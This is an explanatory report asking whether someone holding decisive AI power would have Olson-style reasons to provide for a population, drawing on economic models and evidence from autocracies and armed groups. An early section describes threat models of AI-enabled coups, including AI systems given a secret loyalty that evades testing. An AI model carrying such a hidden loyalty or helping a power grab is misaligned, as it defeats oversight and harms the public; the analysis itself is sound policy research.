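# When would an actor holding decisive AI power have an encompassing interest in others' welfare?

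## What is the question, and who could hold such power?

The economist Mancur Olson tried to explain why rulers who care only about themselves often give their subjects peace and other public goods. His *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) begins with a monarchist villager in southern Italy, quoted in a 1958 book by the political scientist Edward Banfield. The villager said monarchy is the best kind of government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it." Olson disliked this argument when he read it as a student, but he could not deny that someone who owned a country would want it to be productive. It took him many years to work out where the villager had gone wrong.

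Olson argues that a king is less like the owner of one house than the owner of all the wealth in the country, "both tangible and human". Such an owner makes repairs, but he also charges as much as he can for the use of everything, including people's labour. Olson compares him to a rancher, who protects his cattle and gives them water, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk, which is the more usual comparison. The rancher has what Olson calls an encompassing interest, which is a stake in a society's total income large enough that the holder gains by making the society more productive. A ruler who collects a third of any rise in national income has such a stake, and he pays for public order because part of the gain comes back to him.

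The villager and Olson both assumed that a country is worth owning because of its people. A rancher waters his herd because he lives off it. If he could earn more by covering the land with solar panels, he would stop carrying water, even if his character stayed the same. Olson's article describes a similar case, in which hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own subsistence to make guarding him worthwhile. That was good for the neighbours, but a modern population that yields no surplus may be less lucky, since it lives on land and uses energy that a stronger party could put to other purposes.

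Advanced AI could put a ruler in the position of the rancher with the solar panels. Throughout history, owners of capital have depended on workers, and countries have depended on their populations for output and military strength. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that once AI and humanoid robots can supply both, elites will have no incentive to support a universal basic income and some incentive to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education. He presents this as a tail risk, not a forecast. It raises the question of whether any of the owner's interest would remain, and if not, what else might lead such a ruler to provide for people.

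### Decisive AI power and who might hold it

A person or small group has decisive AI power when they control AI systems strong enough that no rival, inside or outside the country, can force them to change course. This report calls them the controller. Ordinary dictators lack this power because their generals can remove them, their officials can delay carrying out orders, and foreign armies can invade. The definition assumes that the AI systems do what the controller wants; AI that pursues its own aims is a separate danger. Others may still be able to hurt a controller they cannot force, for instance by sabotage, which matters later in the report.

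An actor could gain such power by building the AI itself. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, describes how this could happen. If a company or government builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, it has to decide whom the system obeys. The most obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then make the final decision whenever the system's written principles are unclear or somebody wants to change them. If the system's labour quickly becomes more than 99% of the economy, whoever controls the AI may control the world. It would be up to the board whether to give power away, by publishing the model or handing it to political leaders. The essay makes this scenario conditional on rapid and sustained AI progress, in which AI improves AI. It also assumes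 that no rival project reaches superintelligence at about the same time, which is perhaps the more doubtful assumption.

An actor could also gain such power through existing institutions. People who want to seize a state have always needed the cooperation of many others, especially soldiers, and those people could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might remove that obstacle for different actors. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution. The leaders of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, so that a government unknowingly buys systems that obey someone else. A small group inside a company or government could also keep exclusive access to AI with exceptional abilities in strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development.

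It may be hard to say which of these candidates is in charge. In Carvalho's scenario, the largest AI companies grow into partnerships with the state, and governments draw them into the security services because their products have obvious military uses. Executives and officials would then share the power, at least until one side pushed the other out.

Forethought thinks that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once their governments no longer need people for the economy or the army. Its essay lists ways to make that harder. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. Companies could restrict what even their senior executives can do with the models. A controller in the full sense is someone nobody can refuse, and each of these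 measures leaves somebody able to refuse.

### How much human work AI had replaced by late 2026

None of this describes December 2026. AI could do a good deal of work by then, but it had replaced few workers.

AI's abilities were growing fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, use a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Those are largely software tasks, though, and AI does worse on other kinds of paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts how many they complete to a standard that a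 client would accept. The best model completed 2.5% of them when the index first appeared in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, with dates from the newsletter Import AI (2026).

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of the regular tasks of staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a person's work. The two leading models scored 65% on average. A later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), included the strongest public models of the autumn, and still none met Epoch's standard for an employee. AI that does two thirds of a job does not let an employer do without the worker if a person still has to do the remaining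 third and check the rest.

That may be part of why the employment figures show so little disruption. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month. Layoffs in September were 1% of payrolls, which is low by historical standards. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that Goldman Sachs economists expect the larger effect after 2027, and that one of them estimates AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition.

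If AI was already reducing employment, it did so mostly by slowing hiring. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs any faster than before. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied, though higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom could account for some of the gap. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compare recent graduates with older graduates or with young people who had no degree.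 Their study and Kaymak's compare different groups of workers, so both can be right. Any effect is probably still small, since one careful study detected it and another did not.

A ruler who took power at the end of 2026 would therefore have needed the population for nearly everything. This may change soonest in AI research, which is also the job that most directly affects who ends up with decisive AI power. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's assessment of the AI company Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. A company whose AI improves its AI could in principle leave everyone else behind.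 That has not happened so far, as the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, come from competing companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Why a controller might provide, and how much

Suppose an actor does gain decisive AI power. Provision is whatever the controller then spends or leaves for the population's benefit, including order, services and income. A controller might provide because people produce something it wants, because the population or others can hurt it, or because it cares about people. Only the first reason gives the controller an encompassing interest in Olson's sense, so a ruler who pays for pensions out of fear or kindness does not have one.

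These motives can look alike from the outside, since any of them may produce the same pension, but they differ in what would end it. Provision that rests on people's work ends when something cheaper does that work. In Carvalho's account of the welfare state, provision came from fear. Industrialisation brought the threat of socialist revolution, and the advanced economies introduced unemployment insurance, pensions, and public education and healthcare to hold it off. On that account, a government that no longer feared an uprising could stop providing these benefits. Provision out of care does not end when people stop being useful or threatening, but it depends on who the controller happens to be.

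Soldiers are hard to classify, because a ruler needs them and also has to worry that they will turn on him. Carvalho mentions the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, who were among the best swordsmen in the world but no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The samurai lost their usefulness and their ability to threaten anyone at the same time, and they lost their place in society too. The same could happen to conscripts if an army of robots replaced them.

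Care may also depend on the other motives. Carvalho thinks that democratic institutions rest on empathy and national identity as well as on mutual dependence between classes, and he imagines elites who cut their ties with the rest of society and withdraw into isolated households. If people mostly come to care about those they deal with, a controller who needs nobody might in time care about fewer people. This is speculation, and it is easy to imagine a controller who instead grows generous because nobody is a threat any more. But it is a reason not to count on goodwill lasting once the other motives are gone.

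It also matters how much a given motive would lead the controller to give people. The least they could get is survival, which requires food and enough order that they are not killed. The next level is a comfortable income, and above that is a share of wealth and power, meaning property and a say in what happens that the controller can't take back at will.

A motive to keep people alive may not be a motive to protect their incomes or let them vote. Olson's king forbids the murder of his subjects because dead subjects pay no tax, but he taxes them as much as he can. The welfare states that Carvalho describes also protected people's incomes, but a ruler who fears revolt has reason to pay only enough to prevent one. In the worst version of Carvalho's AI scenario, even people's survival is in doubt, because elites might see no reason for most of them to exist once machines can produce what elites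 want more efficiently. A kind controller might make everyone rich but never let them vote.

A share of power also differs from the rest because a controller can feed people, or pay them a generous income, without giving up any control. But if the population has a say that it can enforce, someone can force the controller to change course, so the controller no longer holds decisive AI power.

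## Why would a selfish ruler provide for subjects at all?

A controller who neither fears people nor cares about them might still provide for them if the controller gains from it. Olson came to this idea while reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. Each led an armed band that conquered some territory, then taxed the people there heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits to an unusual extent, and he defeated the fairly large army of the roving bandit White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This seems odd at first, because Feng was robbing them too, and he kept doing it year after year, while the roving bandits soon left.

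A roving bandit gains nothing by leaving food in the barn, since the next gang would take it. People who expect to lose whatever they make produce very little, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit, in Olson's term, is a ruler who settles in one territory and taxes it regularly instead of plundering it. If he takes only part of what people produce, they keep producing, and he ends up with more than he could get by plunder. He also keeps other thieves out, because he can't tax a harvest that somebody else has stolen. Since he collects a share of everything produced, he also gains from providing other public goods whenever they bring in more tax than they cost.

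Everyone gains from peace, and Olson thinks a band of 50 or 100 people can arrange it themselves, because a single family gets a noticeable part of the benefit. In a society of a million, a person who helps to keep order bears the whole burden of that effort but gets only about a millionth of the gain, so hardly anybody contributes. Olson concludes that large populations normally got their governments from whoever could organise the most violence.

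### How much the ruler takes and how much he spends

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire later turned this story into a mathematical model. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) gives a general form of the model, but a simpler version is enough to show how it works.

Let G be the amount the ruler spends on public goods, such as courts, defence and a stable currency, which make the whole economy more productive. Potential output, Y(G), is what the country would produce with those public goods if taxes discouraged nobody from working. It rises with G, though each further unit of spending adds less than the one before. Taxes do discourage people, so at tax rate t they produce only a share r(t) of the potential, and the share falls as the rate goes up. Actual income is therefore r(t)·Y(G). The ruler collects a fraction t of it, pays for the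 public goods and keeps the rest. He wants to make this as large as possible:

t·r(t)·Y(G) − G

A selfish ruler has to choose a tax rate, t, and an amount of spending, G. Raising the tax rate gives him a larger share of a smaller income. He raises it until these two effects cancel out, where r(t) + t·r′(t) = 0. Here r(t) represents production at tax rate t, and r′(t) is how fast production changes as the rate rises. G does not appear in this condition, so his best rate is the same however much he spends. Above that rate, income would fall so much that he would collect less revenue. Olson believes that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could, and that Rome eventually pushed its taxes at least as far.

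One more unit of public goods costs the ruler 1 and raises actual income by r(t)·Y′(G), where Y′(G) is the potential output that the extra unit adds. He gets a fraction t of the increase, so he stops spending when t·r(t)·Y′(G) = 1, which is when the last unit adds 1/t to national income. Under this reciprocal rule, a ruler who gets a share s of extra income funds public goods until the last unit spent adds 1/s units of income. A ruler who takes a third of every increase stops when the last unit adds three. He won't build a road that would bring the country two units of income for each unit it costs, because he would get back only two thirds of his money.

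As a made-up example, suppose r(t) = 1 − t, so that a 50% tax halves production, and Y(G) = 40√G. The ruler's revenue is t(1 − t)Y(G), which is largest at t = 1/2 for any G and equals 10√G there. After paying for public goods he has 10√G − G left, which is largest at G = 25. Potential output is then 200 and actual income is 100. The ruler collects 50 in taxes, spends 25 on public goods and keeps 25, and his subjects keep the other 50.

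Without any public goods, people in this example would produce nothing, so they gain a great deal even from a ruler who cares only about himself. But they would keep much more under a government that taxed only to pay for public goods and wanted people to have as much as possible after tax. That government would set a tax rate of 25% and spend about 56 on public goods. Income would be 225, and people would keep about 169, more than three times what the selfish ruler leaves them.

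The ruler leaves his subjects even that much only because his taxes discourage work. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, also considers a ruler who can charge people a fixed sum regardless of what they earn. This tax doesn't discourage extra work, so the ruler can take everything above the minimum below which people would remove him from power. Since he now gets all of any further gain, he funds every public good that is worth its cost. In the example, he would spend 400 and output would be 800, but people would keep only the minimum.

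No ruler knows enough about people to tax each of them at exactly the rate that would raise the most revenue. Olson thought Stalin had come closer than anyone else, by in effect taxing people at different rates, and that this let the Soviet state take a larger share of output than any other kind of regime. A ruler who learned more about what each person could produce might therefore provide better public goods and still leave people poorer.

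The supply of public goods is also an unreliable measure of how well a ruler treats his subjects. In McGuire's model, people choose how much to work, and some may respond to heavy taxes by working more because they need the money. More labor makes public goods more productive, so a selfish autocrat can supply more of them than a perfectly benevolent government would, even though his subjects are worse off.

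Subjects also cannot easily make up for what the ruler fails to supply. Azfar and McGuire imagine an autocrat who lets a province elect its own government and raise extra taxes for more public goods. They prove that this government would choose not to, even if it cared only about its citizens, because the autocrat's tax is already so high that any addition would do more harm than the new public goods could offset. In their worked example, a local tax of one percentage point would raise about 1 for public goods and leave people about 1 worse off, even after counting what those goods add to output. The proof assumes that both governments buy the same kinds of public goods and that the autocrat does not change his tax.

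### Rulers who also earn a living

An autocrat in this model lives entirely on taxes, while a ruling majority also earns income from jobs and businesses, which falls when taxes discourage work. Olson gives an example in which the revenue-maximising tax is one third. At that rate, the last dollar of tax collected reduces national income by three dollars. An autocrat who takes a third of national income loses one dollar of revenue as a result, so he breaks even. A majority that earns a third of the country's market income loses the same dollar of revenue and another dollar of earnings, so it would do better with a lower tax.

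McGuire writes the ruling group's share of total income as S = F + (1 − F)t, where F is the part of market income that its members earn. They get all of their own earnings, since the tax they pay comes back to them, and a fraction t of everybody else's. With F = 0, the group is an autocrat and S is just the tax rate. As F grows, the group loses more from taxing itself and takes less from others. Here is what happens in the worked example, with rounded figures:

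| Rulers' share of market income | Tax rate | Spending on public goods | National income | Rulers' surplus from taxes | All earnings after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (autocrat) | 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| One quarter | 33% | 44 | 178 | 15 | 119 |
| One third or more | 25% | 56 | 225 | 0 | 169 |

In the last row, the surplus is gone. The tax that pays for public goods already costs the rulers so much in lost earnings that they would end up with less if they raised it to pay themselves. McGuire and Olson called a group with this large a stake super-encompassing. Azfar and McGuire explain that such a group treats people who have no say as well as it treats its own members, even if it doesn't care about them. The one-third threshold comes from the made-up functions and would be different if taxes discouraged people more or less.

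The result depends heavily on the rulers paying the same tax rate as everyone else. If they could exempt themselves, their own earnings would no longer give them a reason to keep other people's taxes down. Rulers in many countries have arranged at least some exemptions for themselves, so I don't expect a real ruling group to become as harmless as the one in the last row.

A group with a very small stake can do more damage than an autocrat. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. Under the reciprocal rule, such a lobby gains from pushing for favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what its members receive. He therefore warns against assuming that democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships.

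The evidence on taxes looks bad for the simple version of the theory. Dourado's *An Olsonian puzzle* compared 162 countries and found that the more democratic ones had larger public sectors. He estimates that in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5% of GDP and a completely democratic one about 37.5%. Spending alone is a weak test, because a government can spend more by supplying more public goods, and in the worked example both the autocrat and the best government spend a quarter of national income on them. But Dourado found the same pattern in tax burdens.

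Factors the model leaves out may explain some of this mismatch. Autocrats can take money in ways that don't show up as taxes, and voters may want healthcare and pensions whether or not these raise output. Still, anyone who used the theory to predict whether autocracies or democracies tax more would have been wrong. This doesn't undermine the claim that a selfish ruler has a reason to provide public goods, since that claim doesn't depend on what majorities do.

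*Do dictatorships redistribute more?* (Kammas and Sarantides, 2019) gets a similar result from a model in which the economy grows. A ruler with a larger encompassing interest sets lower taxes and spends a larger share of the revenue on public services. However, the model represents that interest as the weight a ruler places on citizens' consumption, which might come from affection rather than self-interest. The mathematics would be the same either way, so the model can't show that self-interest explains the ruler's choices.

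### When the ruler might not last

All this assumes that the ruler expects to still be in power when the taxes come in. His planning horizon is how far ahead he considers his own gains and losses when he makes decisions. Olson argues that an autocrat who expects a short tenure gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. Such a ruler also gains by refusing to repay his debts and by printing money that he can spend before prices rise. If he has no reason to think about the future, he behaves like a roving bandit.

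It is possible to work out when he would start seizing property. Suppose that someone owns an orchard which the ruler could seize and sell for V. If he leaves it alone, it yields qV a year, and he collects tqV of that in tax. He counts a unit of income next year as worth δ units now, and he has a probability p of surviving in power from one year to the next. Next year's tax is therefore worth pδ times this year's to him, the tax after that (pδ)² times, and so on. If the orchard lasts indefinitely, the whole stream adds up to tqV/(1 − pδ). Sparing the orchard is at least as good as seizing it when this is no less than V, which means:

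tq ≥ 1 − pδ

If the tax rate is 50%, as in the worked example, the asset yields 20% a year and δ = 0.97, then the left side is 0.1. The ruler spares the asset only if p is at least about 0.93, so he seizes it once his yearly risk of losing power exceeds about 7%. At a constant risk of 7% a year he would last about 14 years on average, so a ruler can have reason to seize the asset even when he isn't about to fall.

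The safer he is, the more kinds of property he leaves alone:

| Yearly risk of losing power | Lowest yearly yield at which he spares an asset |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 45% |

These thresholds are probably too high. Few farms or houses yield 16% a year, and many rulers who were not perfectly secure have let people keep them. Seizing one orchard frightens other owners into planting fewer trees, so the ruler loses tax from their orchards too. He may also struggle to find a buyer who will pay V for property that he could seize again next year. On the other hand, people may invest less even while he leaves their property alone, because they know that he could change his mind and that no court can hold an absolute ruler to a promise.

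A smaller stake makes him more dangerous. If he collected a quarter of the orchard's yield instead of half, he would seize it once his yearly risk of losing power passed 2%. Even a patient ruler, who valued next year's income as much as this year's, would seize the orchard if his risk were above 10%, because he gains nothing from taxes that his successor will collect.

The same arithmetic applies to public goods that take time to pay off. Suppose a school costs 1 today and raises national income only once, ten years from now. A perfectly safe ruler with δ = 0.97 and a half share of income would build it if the gain were at least 2.7. If he had a 7% chance of losing power each year, the gain would have to be about 5.6. He might still pay soldiers to guard this year's harvest, because that protects his income at once. An insecure ruler is therefore likely to neglect education before order.

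A selfish ruler's reason to provide for his subjects depends on how long he expects to hold their particular territory. Olson points out that war can turn a ruler back to plunder even if he is sure of ruling somewhere, because he doesn't know whether he will still hold a given village next year. A ruler who expects his child to inherit the throne may plan beyond his own lifetime, though that doesn't show how much subjects have benefited in practice.

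### Two ways in which a longer view can fail

So far the risk of losing power has been a fixed number. In reality it may depend on the country's wealth, and the ruler can affect that wealth.

Economists have modelled a ruler who stays in office by paying off the groups that could remove him. The more capital the country has, including roads, factories and skills, the more he can pay them. In a poor country he expects to fall soon whatever he does, so he takes what he can. This makes the country poorer, which leaves him less money for his supporters and weakens his position further. A ruler who starts in a richer country takes less and invests. Growth then makes him safer, which gives him more reason to invest.

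There is usually a threshold level of wealth below which a country is in a development trap. A more patient ruler starts investing at a lower level of wealth, but below the threshold even he plunders, because he doesn't expect to be in power for long. Above it, a somewhat insecure ruler who can make himself safer through growth may invest faster than a benevolent government would, leaving people less to consume now.

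Park (2024), in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, makes the opposite assumption, that growth endangers the ruler. In his model, the dictator invests in infrastructure, which creates skilled jobs, and parents educate their children to compete for those jobs. Some of the children acquire democratic values while being educated and become more willing to join protests, so a protest is more likely to bring down the regime. The dictator invests heavily while the country is poor and few people are educated. As the country develops, he invests less and eventually stops, so the economy settles at a moderate level.

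Park then compares dictators by how far ahead they look. Among those who look at least two periods ahead, each further period lowers the level at which the economy settles. A dictator who cares about more years of future income has more to lose from an uprising, so he gives up some growth to avoid one. But a dictator who looks only one period ahead ignores that infrastructure lasts, so he is more likely to let the economy decline, and looking further ahead could lead to a better outcome.

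Park suggests this may help explain why South Korea grew quickly under military rulers who had reason to doubt how long they would last, while North Korea stayed poor under a hereditary dictatorship. The comparison fits the model, but the two countries differed in so many other ways that it is only weak evidence.

The argument also assumes that educated people can overthrow the ruler. Park finds that without a threat from the middle class, the economy either declines or develops fully, depending on investment costs and the regime's stability. Someone with decisive AI power would not face that threat, since by definition nobody could force them out. Park's objection to long horizons would then be much weaker, and the development trap would matter less because it affects rulers who expect to lose power. In this respect at least, a secure controller is closer to Olson's ideal stationary bandit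 than most real autocrats have been.

### Why these rulers need people to work

In each of these models, the ruler's income comes at least partly from people's work. McGuire's citizens choose only how much to work. The households in Kammas and Sarantides supply both labour and savings, and Park's dictator taxes an industrial economy that relies on skilled workers. The share r(t) in the worked example shows how people respond to taxes. Their ability to work less keeps the ruler's tax rate down to 50%, even though they can't vote him out or fight him.

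In McGuire's model, public goods have no value in themselves, and the ruler pays for them only because they raise the production he can tax. He would fund a clinic that gets workers back to the factory, but he would have no reason to fund a hospice. He would pay for a pension only if the prospect of one made younger people work harder.

All dictators provide public goods, according to the survey *Public Good Provision by Dictatorships*, although the amounts generally differ from those in otherwise similar democracies. That does not show that Olson's explanation is right, because theories based on the number of people a leader has to satisfy to stay in office would also predict some provision. McGuire's king stays in power indefinitely without having to pay anyone for it. Empirical work has mostly measured how much the type of government matters and has done less to separate these explanations.

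In Park's model, villagers work outside the industrial economy and the dictator does not tax them, so their work brings him nothing. Their wages still rise when he builds infrastructure, because some of the benefit reaches the countryside. But he builds it because he can tax industrial workers, and without them he would have no reason to build anything the villagers could use.

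## Have rulers with larger or longer stakes treated people better?

Olson's theory predicts that a ruler who can collect more of what people produce will do more to help them produce it, and that a ruler who expects to stay will plunder less. These predictions are hard to test, partly because governments collect most of the world's statistics, so there are few figures on places where a ruler was just starting out. Rulers also choose where to settle, so if an armed group moves into a village that was already about to grow rich, the group will look like the cause of the wealth. A fair test needs a case where the value of a territory, or the ruler's hold on it, changed for reasons unrelated to the people who live there.

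### More to tax

In 2000, Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used coltan, a mineral that miners dig by hand in eastern Congo. Speculators pushed the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it crashed around Christmas. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) uses this boom to study the armed groups that controlled much of the region. They ranged from village self-defence militias to groups that served foreign interests, and later included Congolese soldiers who ran protection rackets for their own profit. Some of them governed in detail. By 2017, one militia ruled 108 villages, took a census to collect a poll tax, issued mining permits and had its own anthem.

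There were no official records of any of this, so a team of surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, working out with local people what had happened there every year since 1995.

Coltan is easy to tax because porters carry it out of the mine in bags of up to 75 kilograms, and an armed group can stop them on the road. When the price rose, groups took control of coltan mines, taxed the output and provided security. Sánchez de la Sierra estimates that a doubling of the price raised an index of these activities by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the index normally varies). The effect came from mines near airstrips, where traders could fly the coltan out. This is what Olson would expect, since a mine that nobody can export from yields little tax. But groups fought over the mines before they provided this security, and the share of coltan districts that suffered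 an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000.

Gold is different, because a miner finds only a few grams a day and can hide them. When its price soared after 2006, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent their money. They sold work permits and taxed the food markets. A doubling of the gold price raised an index of control and protection in these villages by 0.33 standard deviations. It also led groups to set up more tax offices, since taxing a whole village takes more organisation than stopping porters. The coltan boom instead led groups in villages near coltan mines to dismantle tax offices and courts they no longer needed.

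The groups therefore protected whatever they could tax. When a mine became more valuable, nearby villagers could end up with less justice, because the group's stake in one product was much narrower than an encompassing interest.

A group that makes a village more productive may still take all of the gain. Sánchez de la Sierra therefore measured welfare by how much cattle households acquired, how many weddings they held, which are expensive there, and how many people moved in. In 2003 several armed groups agreed to withdraw as part of a peace deal, so he could compare villages that lost their rulers with villages that had none. Rule by a militia had raised welfare by about 0.7 standard deviations. Rule by the largest foreign-linked group had made no clear difference, although such groups guarded the mines about as often as the militias did.

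Sánchez de la Sierra's explanation is that the militias also cared about the population, but the details only partly fit. The gain came from the larger regional militias, which households considered legitimate in only 20% of cases, hardly more than the 17% for the foreign-linked groups. Army units also had few ethnic ties to the villages, yet a simpler comparison suggests that people did better under them too. The militias may have differed from the outsiders in another way, such as how long they expected to stay.

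These results rest on people's memories of events up to 20 years earlier, and they depend somewhat on the period studied. When Sánchez de la Sierra repeated the coltan estimate for every possible span of years, it was positive in 70% of them. The indices count taxes as well as protection, so a higher score does not always mean villagers were better off. Still, nobody in Congo could have influenced Sony's plans, which makes it hard to argue that the armed groups simply followed prosperity.

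### Large stakes in something other than people's income

A larger stake can also lead a ruler to provide services for reasons other than taxing people. In Medellín, Colombia, gangs settle disputes and provide security in many neighbourhoods, although the state is also strong there. The city's internal borders changed in 1987, which put some blocks closer to state security forces than others for three decades. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024), in *Gang rule*, used this change to study how gangs respond to the state. They found that gangs governed more where state forces were closer, mainly in neighbourhoods with the highest potential drug profits. In an experiment, two years of more intensive city government in selected neighbourhoods did not reduce gang rule either.

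In interviews with Blattman and colleagues, leaders from 30 criminal groups in Medellín said that governing keeps the police out and the residents loyal, which protects the gangs' other business. The gangs with the most drug money to lose therefore provided the most governance. This matches a quick reading of Olson, but a gang that no longer feared the police could keep the drug money and stop settling disputes. The comparison covers only one city, where gangs share their territory with a working state, so it can't show what they would do if they ruled alone.

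Leopold II shared power with parliament as king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, but from 1885 to 1908 he was also the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, which he never visited. In Belgium, parliament restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote during his reign. In the Congo, he claimed all land he considered vacant, along with the rubber and ivory on it. His agents took hostages to force villagers to gather the rubber, and they killed or mutilated people who did not bring enough. Historians estimate that millions died, though nobody had counted the population beforehand.

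Leopold had a far larger claim on what the Congo produced than on what Belgium produced, so if only the size of his stake mattered, he should have treated the Congolese better than the Belgians. But in Olson's model, people's freedom to work less limits how much a ruler takes, and hostage-taking removed that limit. Leopold's stake was also mostly in exports, so he lost little that year if a village could not grow food because its men were in the forest. He may also have been in a hurry, because the rubber came from wild vines and rubber plantations elsewhere were going to bring the price down.

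The case is a poor test of Olson's theory, though. Ministers and parliament made most of the decisions in Belgium, so the comparison is mainly between a king whom others could restrain and one whom nobody could. Leopold also needed the support of many Belgians and hardly any Congolese, which is another possible explanation for why he treated them so differently, apart from the size of his stake. The Congo does show that a ruler can badly need people's labour and still treat them with extreme cruelty.

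### When a ruler loses his hold on a territory

The best test of whether a longer planning horizon matters also comes from eastern Congo. The FDLR, an armed group that grew out of the forces behind the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, is known for its brutality and has weak ties to the Congolese, so kindness is unlikely to explain its behavior. By 2009 it had controlled most of one chiefdom for years. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) found that the group ran courts in 94% of the villages surveyed there and almost never attacked those villages. It collected about $500 a year in poll tax from each village, six times what it got from pillage.

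In March 2009, 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers moved against the FDLR, which had about 6,000 fighters. They stopped it from taxing most of the villages but could not defeat it. The fighters withdrew to a nearby forest and came back at night to steal. Pillaging by the FDLR rose by 350% in the villages it used to tax and did not change elsewhere. A former member of an armed group said that those who can't hold a village for long "know they are not secure, thus there is nothing to save."

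This is close to what the orchard example in the previous section predicts for a ruler whose chance of keeping the orchard suddenly drops to almost nothing. Henn and colleagues also found no sign that the attacks were revenge, a by-product of fighting with the army or part of a nationwide change in the FDLR's behaviour.

The evidence is limited because it comes from only 18 villages in the chiefdom, all ruled by the same group. The soldiers also took away both the FDLR's current and future income, so its men may have raided because they were hungry, not because they expected less income later. Both explanations support Olson's view that taxing had kept the group from plundering, but only the second is about planning horizons.

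*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, the 2025 version of the study, reports no increase in plunder where the state instead made deals with rebels, though the deals damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

Before the operation, a long horizon had made the FDLR stop robbing the villages it ruled, but the group still did not protect them well. People thought that somebody was providing effective security in 22% of those villages, compared with 38% elsewhere.

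### Years in power

Studies of national rulers have usually counted how long they have been in office. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, including Olson, 1996) uses six measures of how secure property and contracts were, going back as far as 1969. These included ratings sold to foreign investors, bankers' opinions of how likely a government was to default, and inflation. Another was the share of money that people kept in banks rather than in cash, because people who distrust the courts and the government prefer cash.

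Clague and colleagues argue that an autocrat who has held power for years is likely to keep it. An officer obeys because he expects the other officers to obey, and each year of obedience strengthens that expectation. Between 1948 and 1982, an autocrat had a 32% chance of facing a coup attempt in his first year and a 20% chance in his second, but less than 10% in most years after the sixth.

Within the same country, five of the six measures improved significantly the longer an autocrat had ruled, compared with only one for elected leaders. This fits the theory, because courts in an established democracy protect property whoever is in office. The measures also improved little over time under autocrats facing a partly effective legislature, so the pattern came mainly from rulers whom nobody could restrain.

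The improvements were small, however. Between an autocrat's second and twenty-fifth years in power, the share of money in banks rose by about three percentage points, and a 50-point index of the risks to investors improved by just over one point. The sample also left out most communist countries, so it missed some of the most secure rulers of the period. And a ruler can respect foreign investors' property while ordinary people go hungry. Other economists have since found the opposite, that property is less secure under regimes that last longer.

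The results for economic growth fit Olson's theory less well. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) covers 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. Annual growth was about 0.13 percentage points lower for each extra year a ruler had been in office. After 20 years the difference is 2.6 points, more than the region's average growth rate of about 1.6%. If growth fell by 0.13 points every year for 20 years, income would end up about 22% lower than if growth had stayed at its initial rate.

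The pattern was strongest in single-party states and in countries that had recently become independent. It disappeared in countries with a long history of statehood, and Papaioannou and van Zanden found no clear effect in oil states. They also held investment constant. If secure rulers encourage growth by making people more willing to invest, as Olson thought, their estimate leaves out much of the benefit he predicted.

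The two sets of results could both be right. Clague and colleagues gave most weight to the early years of a ruler's tenure, so that going from 2 years to 10 counted as much as going from 10 to 50. Papaioannou and van Zanden weighted every year equally. A ruler might make property safer while he is consolidating his power and then damage the economy over the following decades. In that case, Olson's theory would describe only the first part of a long reign.

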